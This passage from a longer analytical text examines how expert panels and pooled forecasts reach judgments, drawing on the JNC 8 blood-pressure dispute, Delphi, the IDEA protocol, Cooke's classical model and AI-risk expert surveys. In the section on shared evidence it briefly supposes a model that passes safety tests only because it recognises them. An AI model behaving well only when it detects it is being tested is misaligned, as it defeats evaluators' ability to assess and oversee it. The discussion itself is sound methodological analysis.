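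The grid lets a panel see where its members disagree, but readers learn of these disagreements only if the panel publishes the votes. Under the Institute of Medicine's standards, a panel should provide "a description and explanation of any differences of opinion" for each recommendation. The explanation helps a doctor judge whether the dissenters' concern applies to a particular patient. The wording does not require names, a tally or a separate statement. A review of a random sample of guidelines published between 2006 and 2011 found that they rarely described differences of opinion, according to the HMP Global Learning Network's *IOM Standards and Clinical Practice Guidelines*. Most of those guidelines would have predated the standard, so the finding is better evidence of earlier practice than of compliance.

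### Does membership decide the result?

A panel's conclusion may depend on who sits on it. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members of the same group and 30 that compared whole groups. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to judge it appropriate more often than doctors who did not. People whose work would be measured against a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Apart from specialty, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that the characteristics of members or groups mattered, and no clear pattern by country.

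In *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) report that the review included five comparisons of single-specialty and mixed panels, and that the mixed panel was more conservative in all five. They add that there was no gold standard to show which panel was right. In *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006) likewise note that earlier research showed that a panel's membership affects its advice, but not which membership an organiser should choose. The usual argument for mixed panels is that the members' biases offset one another, which is plausible but hard to prove.

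An experiment in England, published in 2004, came closer to a test because it compared panels' judgments with research findings. The researchers divided 135 general practitioners (GPs) and 42 mental health professionals into 16 groups. The groups rated the appropriateness of cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Each participant rated the treatments alone, attended a facilitated meeting, and then rated them again.

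The researchers varied whether a group was mixed or contained only GPs, whether it received a literature review, and whether it was told to assume realistic or ideal health-service resources. The groups' judgments agreed with the research evidence in 51 percent of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when a group had the literature review, when it contained only GPs, and when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed. The assumption about resources made no difference.

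The result for GPs counts against the usual advice, because the mixed groups followed the evidence less closely. But 16 groups are too few to settle the question, and a clinician may have a good reason to depart from the average trial result in a particular scenario. The effect of prior beliefs is harder to excuse, since it means that a panel may accept evidence most readily when its members already believe what the evidence shows. The literature review did help, which fits Antman's findings. The experiment also suggests that agreement among members is a poor guide to quality, because two of the three features changed how often the groups agreed with the research, but none changed how much members disagreed within their groups.

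Other studies have found that separate panels on the same subject often use different sources or reach different answers. Among 15 guidelines on type 2 diabetes from 13 countries, only 18 percent of the citations appeared in more than one guideline. Two independent panels that used the same evidence summary and a formal consensus process agreed only moderately on when to investigate patients with angina. *When probiotics guidelines differ* (2026) explains that panels can apply GRADE to the same studies and still differ over how far to mark down imprecise results or how much a small benefit matters.

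Anyone choosing assessors for an AI model faces the same problem of bias. The engineers who built the model are like doctors judging a procedure they perform, and colleagues who have spent years warning about such models have commitments too. A mixed panel includes both biases, but whoever picks the members determines the balance between them.

### JNC 8: a panel that split over blood pressure

In 2008 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute convened a panel, the Eighth Joint National Committee (JNC 8), to update the national guideline on high blood pressure. The previous committee had told doctors to bring most patients' systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, below 140 millimetres of mercury.

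The new panel followed modern practice. Organisers chose its members from more than 400 nominees. An outside team reviewed the literature, and the panel considered only randomised trials. Four members had ties to industry or other potential conflicts of interest, and members with conflicts could discuss the affected matters but not vote on them. The panel aimed for unanimity but accepted a two-thirds majority, or 75 percent for recommendations based on expert opinion.

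*2014 Evidence-Based Guideline for the Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (James, Oparil and colleagues, 2014) appeared online in December 2013. Its panel relaxed the blood pressure target for people aged 60 or over in the general population from below 140 to below 150, and graded this as a strong recommendation with the top grade, A. It kept the target of below 140 for younger adults, and loosened the previous committee's target for people with diabetes or chronic kidney disease from below 130 to below 140. The panel based the last two recommendations on expert opinion.

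Good trials showed that lowering older people's systolic blood pressure to below 150 mm Hg reduced strokes, heart failure and coronary heart disease. The evidence that a target of 140 was no better than 150 was much weaker. Two trials had found no extra benefit from the lower target, but their results were too imprecise to rule out a clinically important one, and the panel rated this evidence as low quality. The A grade therefore fitted the advice to get people to at least below 150, but not the decision to stop aiming for 140, which was the part that would change what doctors did.

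The panel also handled missing evidence differently for the two age groups. For people under 60, it had no good trials of any systolic target, and it kept 140 partly because it saw no compelling reason to change. For older people, it had trials supporting 150 and none clearly supporting 140, so it dropped the stricter target. One defence of this difference is that the evidence for older people was better. Even so, an otherwise healthy patient's target would loosen by 10 points on their sixtieth birthday, at an age when stroke risk is rising.

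Five members disagreed. A short paragraph in the main report explained that some members wanted to keep 140 because there was not enough evidence to raise the target in high-risk groups, including Black patients, people with cardiovascular disease and people with several risk factors. The paragraph gave their reason, in line with the Institute of Medicine's standard, but not how many members held the view or who they were. The abstract did not mention the disagreement and stated that there was "strong evidence" for the goal of below 150.

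On January 13, 2014, less than four weeks later, the five published their own paper in another journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, with "the minority view" in its title. They were Jackson Wright, Lawrence Fine, Daniel Lackland, Gbenga Ogedegbe and Cheryl Dennison Himmelfarb. Until then, outsiders had not known exactly how the panel had split, according to MDedge, a medical news service. Wright told an interviewer that the main article "was not the place to discuss a dissenting view" (NEJM (2014)). The five accepted the panel's other main recommendations.

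They argued that anyone who wanted to loosen an established target should have to show that doing so was safe. Wright also pointed to the number of people affected. Among patients over 60 who were not taking blood-pressure drugs, the median systolic pressure was 152, so about half would no longer qualify for treatment, as I.M. Matters' *For hypertension, how low to go?* (2014) reported. Patients already on drugs had a median of 134, and Wright feared that doctors would cut back their treatment. The majority had tried to prevent that by adding that patients who had reached a pressure below 140 without side effects did not need to change their medication. Paul James, the panel's co-chair, agreed that the new target was "definitely controversial", according to MDedge's *JNC 8 relaxes elderly systolic target below 150 mm Hg*.

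The split was close to the panel's voting thresholds. The main report has 17 authors, not including Fine, and mentions a senior scientist from the institute, apparently Fine, who withdrew from authorship before publication, which brings the total to 18. If the five all voted against the new target and the other 13 all voted for it, support was 72 percent. That was enough for a recommendation based on trials but short of the 75 percent required for one based on expert opinion. The same vote would have been too low if the panel had classed the move from 140 to 150 as expert opinion because the evidence comparing the two was poor.

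Recent panels still require very different levels of agreement. The *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, on treating the swallowing disorder achalasia, aims for unanimity, accepts 80 percent agreement if that fails, and commits the panel to documenting any issue it cannot resolve. The *Protocol for a clinical practice guideline on acupuncture* (2026), for low back pain, uses the GRADE grid with looser limits. A majority in a single box of the grid decides both the direction and the strength of a recommendation, and more than 70 percent on one side yields a weak recommendation. The table applies these rules to a split of 13 to 5.

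| Rule | Share needed | Result of a 13–5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| JNC 8, based on trials | Two-thirds | Passes |
| JNC 8, based on expert opinion | 75% | Fails |
| Surviving Sepsis Campaign | 50%, with fewer than 20% preferring the alternative | Fails, since 28% preferred the alternative |
| Achalasia protocol | 80% | Fails, and the report documents the issue |
| Acupuncture protocol | More than 50% in one box, or more than 70% on one side | Passes, with a strength that depends on how the 13 divide |

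A reader who sees only "the panel recommends" cannot tell which of these thresholds the recommendation met. The threshold matters most when a panel is divided, which is also when readers most need to know the vote.

Harold Sox (2014), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of the Guideline for Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults*, judged the JNC 8 guideline against four of the Institute of Medicine's standards. He thought it met the standards on conflicts of interest, systematic review and explaining the reasoning "with room to spare", but may have fallen short on external review because the panel had not published a draft for public comment. The panel had also lost its sponsor in June 2013, when the heart institute announced that it was handing its guideline work to two specialist societies. The panel published in *JAMA* instead of submitting its text to them. Sox's editorial appeared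 on the same day as the guideline and did not discuss the split. A panel can follow a careful procedure and still leave a serious dispute over what the evidence implies.

### What the SPRINT trial settled

The next large trial, SPRINT (the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial), reported in 2015. It enrolled 9,361 Americans aged 50 or over who had raised blood pressure and a high risk of heart disease, but no diabetes or previous stroke, and randomly assigned them to a target systolic pressure below 120 or below 140. The sponsors stopped the trial early, after a median of 3.3 years, because patients with the lower target were doing so much better. Each year, 1.65 percent of them had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or related death, against 2.19 percent of the other group. In total, 155 patients in the lower-target group died of any cause, against 210 in the other. The stricter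 treatment also did harm, as 4.1 percent of patients in that group had acute kidney injury or failure, against 2.5 percent in the other.

The oldest patients also benefited. Williamson, Supiano and colleagues analysed the 2,636 participants aged 75 or over and counted 102 cardiovascular events in the group aiming for 120 and 148 in the group aiming for 140.

SPRINT supports the dissenters only indirectly, because it assigned nobody to a target of 150 and so did not test the choice that had divided JNC 8. Its less strictly treated patients averaged about 135, already below the dissenters' target of 140. But if lowering systolic pressure from about 135 to about 121 prevents a quarter of cardiovascular events, it would be odd if lowering it from 150 to 140 prevented none. Observational studies had also found that risk rises steadily with blood pressure.

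That inference calls for caution. SPRINT stopped early, and trials that do so tend to overstate benefits. Its staff measured blood pressure with automatic devices, often while the patient rested alone. This gives lower readings than a hurried clinic visit, so 120 in the trial may correspond to something closer to 130 in ordinary practice. The trial also excluded patients with diabetes or a previous stroke, who might respond differently. And a 2015 trial can't settle whether the majority read the 2013 evidence correctly, because a panel can judge its evidence fairly and still be wrong. The panel was overconfident in giving a strong grade to a target that the next trial could easily undermine.

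A Chinese trial published in 2021 came closer to the disputed range. It assigned 8,511 people aged 60 to 80 to a target of 110 to 129 or 130 to 149, and the lower target reduced cardiovascular events by about a quarter. But patients in the less strict group averaged about 135, so even this trial did not compare people whose blood pressure was actually 150 with people at 140.

Panels that had the SPRINT results still disagreed at first, and two guidelines published in 2017 set main targets for older patients that were 20 points apart. The American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians kept the target of below 150 for people aged 60 or over, as a strong recommendation based on high-quality evidence. They added weaker advice to consider 140 for patients with a previous stroke or a high cardiovascular risk, which was close to the dissenters' worry about high-risk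 groups. An editorial in the family physicians' journal, *Pharmacologic Treatment of Hypertension in Adults 60 Years and Older: A Guideline You Can Trust*, defended the guideline. Later that year, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the target to below 130 for most adults, including people over 65 living independently.

The two panels had different members as well as different goals. Family doctors worry about the side effects of extra drugs in frail patients, while cardiologists see patients who have had heart attacks. Paul Whelton, who chaired the cardiology panel, had also led SPRINT's steering committee, and the panel included Wright and Dennison Himmelfarb from the JNC 8 minority as well as two members of the majority. The family physicians' academy declined to endorse the cardiology panel's guideline. SPRINT's researchers had also been on both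 sides of the JNC 8 split. Wright, Fine and the majority's co-chair, Suzanne Oparil, all co-wrote Williamson and colleagues' analysis. A rule excluding everyone with an intellectual stake would have removed some of the people who knew the evidence best.

The family physicians later changed their position, and the strong recommendation in their 2022 guideline was a target of below 140 over 90 for adults with high blood pressure. Eight years earlier, the JNC 8 minority had argued for the same systolic target for everyone under 80.

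## The case for separate estimates combined by rule

The JNC 8 panel had worked together for years before it split over blood pressure. By the time a panel like that votes, members know what the chair thinks and which colleagues agree, so 18 votes may reflect far fewer than 18 independent opinions. Defenders of structured elicitation think this loss of independence matters more than who writes the report. They want an organiser to collect everyone's estimate before anyone speaks, let the experts discuss their reasons, collect a second private estimate from each, and combine the results by a rule announced in advance.

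Private first estimates stop the most famous speaker from setting the range for everyone else. Discussion then brings out evidence that only one person has, such as the fifth assessor's test log in the invented example. A second private estimate lets people change their minds, or refuse to, without losing face. A rule for combining the estimates, fixed beforehand, keeps the organiser from picking whichever average suits the employer. Averaging also cancels some of the experts' errors, as long as they don't all make the same ones.

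### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s. It works through questionnaires:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone, with reasons.
2. The organiser sends back the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts keep or revise their answers.
4. After a set number of rounds, or when answers stop moving, the organiser reports the final spread.

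Anonymity keeps reputations out of the exchange, as private voting does on medical panels, but it also means nobody can question the person who gave an odd-looking answer. People may also move towards the middle simply because they can see where it is, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") grew out of Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity. It adds direct discussion among the experts to the Delphi method. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, chosen for diversity as well as knowledge. Age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well.

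The experts first investigate the questions separately, and may consult anyone except one another. For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For a quantity, each expert also says how sure they are that the truth lies within their range. The organiser then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level of confidence. If an expert's best guess is 20 and they are 50 percent sure that the truth lies between 10 and 30, their range at 80 percent becomes 4 to 36.

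Next, the experts see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true figure very high or very low. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, but nobody has to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages those.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one estimated 0.5 or lower, and the outlier pulled the mean up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the outlier, and the mean fell to 0.32, nearer the true figure of 0.14. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller test on natural resource questions, in which pooled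 estimates almost always beat individual ones and the discussion round improved both.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. The classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Scientists used it to advise on the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses over the same period in public health, aviation safety and earthquake resistance. Others have applied it to melting ice sheets.

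Alongside the real questions, the organiser asks perhaps ten test questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. For each question, an expert typically gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The organiser then calculates two scores.

The calibration score, which Cooke prefers to call "statistical accuracy", measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert claims. With ten questions and 90 percent ranges, the truth should fall outside about one range. If it falls outside five, the score is roughly 0.002, because an expert whose ranges really were 90 percent reliable would do that badly about once in 600 tries. The full calculation also checks whether the truth falls above and below the expert's middle values about equally often.

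The information score rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well on calibration by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.

The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. An expert who scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information gets a weight of 0.5, and a more confident colleague who scores 0.001 and 3 gets 0.003, so the first has more than 99 percent of the total weight. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by much less, so an overconfident expert can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges. Experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the organiser sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best on the test questions.

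Testing experts' calibration seems worthwhile, because credentials are a weak guide to it. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate.

It is harder to check whether the weights improve the final answer, because the true answers to the real questions seldom become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used the test questions instead. For each of the same 33 studies, they computed the weights from 80 percent of the test questions, scored the weighted forecast on the remaining 20 percent, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted forecast beat the plain average in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the weighted forecast would win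 that many studies less than once in a thousand tries.

The weighted forecasts' advantage came from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions they were about twice as informative as the plain averages but only about three-quarters as well calibrated. That trade-off is doubtful when assessing a catastrophe, where a narrow range in the wrong place can do more damage than a wide one. The overall gain also shrank, from a typical score 3.4 times that of the plain average on the questions used to set the weights to 1.4 times on the hidden questions.

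Cooke was defending his own method, and other researchers had found weaker evidence for it. Robert Clemen found that the weighted forecast beat the plain average in 9 of 14 earlier studies, too few to rule out chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in one analysis but not in a larger one. Cooke objects that these tests removed one question at a time, which favours the plain average because dropping a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

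Colson and Cooke also criticise IDEA for combining experts' ranges by averaging their lower limits and then their upper limits. If one expert says 0 to 10 and another says 90 to 100, the result is 45 to 55, a range that both experts consider wrong. Forecasts combined this way failed a standard calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the problem but keep the method for now because it is quick and participants understand it.

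### The rule is a judgment too

The five assessors in the invented example gave 1, 2, 2, 5 and 30 percent. Their median is 2 percent and their mean is 8 percent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 30 percent becomes 30/70, or 0.43. The five odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.0394, which converts back to a probability of 0.0394/1.0394, or 3.8 percent.

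The company's rule is to halt above 5 percent. The table shows whether the company would halt under each method, and how high the fifth assessor's estimate would have to be to require a halt if the other four stayed the same. The last two rows use Cooke's weights, with the other four assessors sharing the remaining weight equally.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Decision | Fifth estimate needed for a halt |
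|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | Continue | No estimate is high enough |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.8% | Continue | Above 65% |
| Mean | 8% | Halt | Above 15% |
| Cooke's weights, if the fifth assessor fails the test | 2.5% | Continue | No estimate is high enough |
| Cooke's weights, if the fifth assessor earns half the weight | 16% | Halt | Above 7.5% |

Good arguments exist for more than one of these rules. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the organiser combines the estimates. If a new test result triples every assessor's odds, the combined odds also triple, and the estimate becomes 10.6 percent in either order. The plain mean gives 17 percent if each assessor updates first, but 21 percent if the organiser averages first and then updates.

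However, with the geometric mean of odds, one assessor who is nearly certain that nothing will go wrong can sharply lower the combined estimate. If the assessor who said 1 percent had said one in a million, the combined estimate would fall from 3.8 to 0.6 percent, while the plain mean would fall only from 8 to 7.8 percent. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave an even lower estimate, an overall risk of 0.00002 percent.

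The choice of averaging method also matters. Colson and Cooke show that if two experts say 1 percent and 99 percent, the arithmetic mean is 50 percent, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10 percent, and the harmonic mean is about 2 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50 percent.

The plain mean suits a case in which one assessor may know something the others don't, because it treats each assessor as having an equal chance of being right. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when everyone has read the same evidence and their estimates differ mostly through noise. An organiser who decides which case applies after seeing the estimates is in effect choosing the conclusion, so the rule has to be public before the first questionnaire goes out. Reporting the result under two or three rules also lets readers see whether the decision depends on the choice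 of rule.

### What 272 experts agreed on

The largest Delphi study of AI risk is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

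The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming sensible, affordable safeguards. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, colleagues' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

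On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons. With safeguards, both estimates fell to 12 percent.

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and at least 60 percent were on the median itself. (The paper's supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent.) The experts reached consensus mostly on extreme ratings. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent met the standard, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The experts agreed that AI users and the public are highly vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear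 most of the responsibility.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. The differences were larger for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The study applied no consensus test to the severity estimates. When each expert named three top concerns, no risk was on more than 27 percent of the lists. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

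Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the 18 risks together give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. That figure assumes that the risks are independent and that each has a 10 percent chance, but the researchers did not ask about the combined risk, and the catastrophes are probably linked. They also call 10 percent a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. Later in the paper, though, they argue that many safety frameworks would treat a 10 percent risk as intolerable, which relies too heavily on an imprecise threshold.

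### A panel that forecasts the same year by year

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecasts.

For one question, the experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

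| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A company that wants a single figure from this table still has to judge how fast AI will progress.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent.

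These forecasts look much lower than the MIT ones for 2030, but the questions differ. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, while the MIT study set its threshold at one million deaths or a large financial loss. The kind of expert may matter too. Saeri and colleagues note that they chose specialists in AI risk, who have no record as forecasters, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. On the smaller disaster, however, the superforecasters gave the higher probability.

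### An attempt to argue the difference away

If separate estimates stay far apart, the obvious next step is to bring the two sides together for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, funded by Open Philanthropy, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed.

The eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, came through referrals from Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community, a movement that gives high priority to risks from AI. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they read, forecast, debated online and held video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this work, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31.

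At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 percent. Even the fall from 25 to 20 had little to do with the sceptics, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

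Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the organisers found little sign of misunderstanding. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the sides together. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities to operate on their own. The answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

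The deeper difference was that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group reasoned from what humans had done to less intelligent species. When the organisers asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates were much closer, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

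No rule can resolve a gap like the one that remained for 2100. Treated as two estimates, the final medians of 20 and 0.12 percent have a mean of about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 percent. A company with a 5 percent limit would halt under the first rule and continue under the second.

### Objections and replies

Critics say pooled numbers look more exact than they are. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around their highest risk estimate, but it shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If all of them shared a mistake, the interval would be just as narrow. The usual reply is that a phrase such as "substantial risk" hides even more uncertainty, and that an organiser can show it by publishing each estimate alongside the average, as Hemming and colleagues recommend.

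A harder objection is that Cooke's model depends on test questions, and there aren't ten past AI catastrophes to ask experts about. Organisers could use short-term questions instead. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks for forecasts of the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026, and a developer could ask its assessors to predict the results of safety tests before running them. This would at least expose assessors who are routinely overconfident. It can't show who is right about an unprecedented disaster, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that short-term results would not settle that disagreement.

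Even short-term questions need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the models had already been released.

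Pooling also produces a number with no argument behind it. None of the five assessors believes that the risk is 3.8 percent, so nobody can defend the figure or say what would change it. Critics of Carlsmith could at least attack a particular premise. Defenders answer that the procedure can collect reasons along with the numbers, as both Delphi and IDEA do. Researchers can also map the reasons afterwards. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down opinions given by guests on a long-running interview podcast. The speakers left at least one step of the argument unstated for 76 percent of the conclusions. The two sides of the debate over whether AI threatens human existence disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and seldom about present facts. A map like that gives a decision-maker something to investigate, though someone still has to judge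 which side's forecasts are better.

The last objection, familiar from medical panels, is that whoever picks the experts can determine the answer in advance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. An organiser, including an AI company surveying its own staff, could get almost any average between the lowest and highest of these figures by changing the mix of experts. Academics made up two-thirds of Field's respondents and safety researchers about 9 percent, so a plain average of the sample mostly reflects academics' views.

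Recruiting experts with different backgrounds, as IDEA requires, makes a lopsided panel less likely but doesn't settle how many of each kind to invite. Cooke's method addresses this by weighting experts by their scores on test questions. Until there are good test questions for AI, an organiser can report each group's estimates separately, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, so readers can see how much the answer depends on which group they trust.

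## Are groups more accurate than a single expert?

The arguments for panels and for pooled estimates both depend on several people judging better than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic proof in 1785, but it holds only under strict conditions. Researchers have since run experiments on how real groups share evidence, talk and vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

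Suppose five judges must decide whether a model is dangerous, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three judges are. Exactly three are right 34.6 percent of the time, exactly four 25.9 percent and all five 7.8 percent, so the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. A panel of 101 such judges would be right about 98 percent of the time.

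The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right about 32 percent of the time.

Condorcet assumed that the judges were equally good. When they aren't, a panel can do worse than its best member. If an expert who is right 80 percent of the time votes equally with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 74 percent of the time. The panel would need twelve such colleagues to beat the expert alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), unequal ability is the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better.

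This is a good mathematical argument for a single author, but only if someone can identify the 80 percent expert. Credentials are a poor guide to who that is, and calculating Cooke's weights requires test questions with known answers.

People may also be better at judging some parts of a question than others. This matters in cases like that of Ana, Ben and Chloe, where voting on the steps and voting on the conclusion gave different answers. The group is more likely to be right if it votes on whichever its members judge better, the individual steps or the overall danger.

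### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Judges who vote in secret without conferring can still make the same mistake, because they may have read the same misleading test result or learned the same flawed method. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as such a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the shared evidence points to the truth. Adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

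Suppose a model's test results are accurate 90 percent of the time, and each assessor interprets them correctly 70 percent of the time. One assessor is then right 66 percent of the time, a panel of five 77 percent and a panel of thousands 90 percent. Adding members reduces errors from misreading the results, but not errors in the results themselves. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, a larger panel would be more likely to clear it.

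A similar limit applies when experts give numbers and an organiser averages them. Statisticians measure how widely an expert's errors scatter by their variance, the average squared distance from the typical error. If *n* equally good experts make errors with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, the variance of their average is one expert's variance multiplied by

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

The correlation between experts' errors is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. At 0, averaging ten experts' estimates cuts the variance to 10% of a single expert's. At 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 55%, which makes the typical error about a quarter smaller, and adding more experts can't bring the variance below 50%.

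*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) expresses this effect as the number of independent sources that would provide as much information as a group of dependent ones. The table shows this number for panels of three sizes.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts are worth | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
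| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A panel can also become more consistent without becoming much less biased. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates the lasting preferences that people with similar training share from the chance variation in each judgment. Averaging twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 cuts the chance variation to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. People may therefore trust the panel more than they should because its answers are steadier.

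Researchers have measured these correlations among AI models that judge other models' work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

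When assessors share an employer, test results and training, their errors are likely to be correlated. Nobody can calculate how strongly for catastrophes that haven't happened, but 0.5 is a reasonable figure for illustration. At that correlation, doubling a staff panel from five to ten lowers the variance of its average from 0.60 to 0.55 of a single expert's. Adding one outsider to the original five lowers it to 0.44, if the outsider is equally good and makes unrelated errors. Adding any number of staff instead could not lower it below 0.50.

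### Hidden profiles

Panels could overcome some of these limits if their members knew different things and told one another. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example of what psychologists call a hidden profile. Three people are deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others don't. Each person alone has more evidence for guilt than for innocence, so they would vote unanimously to convict. If they shared their evidence, they would have three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

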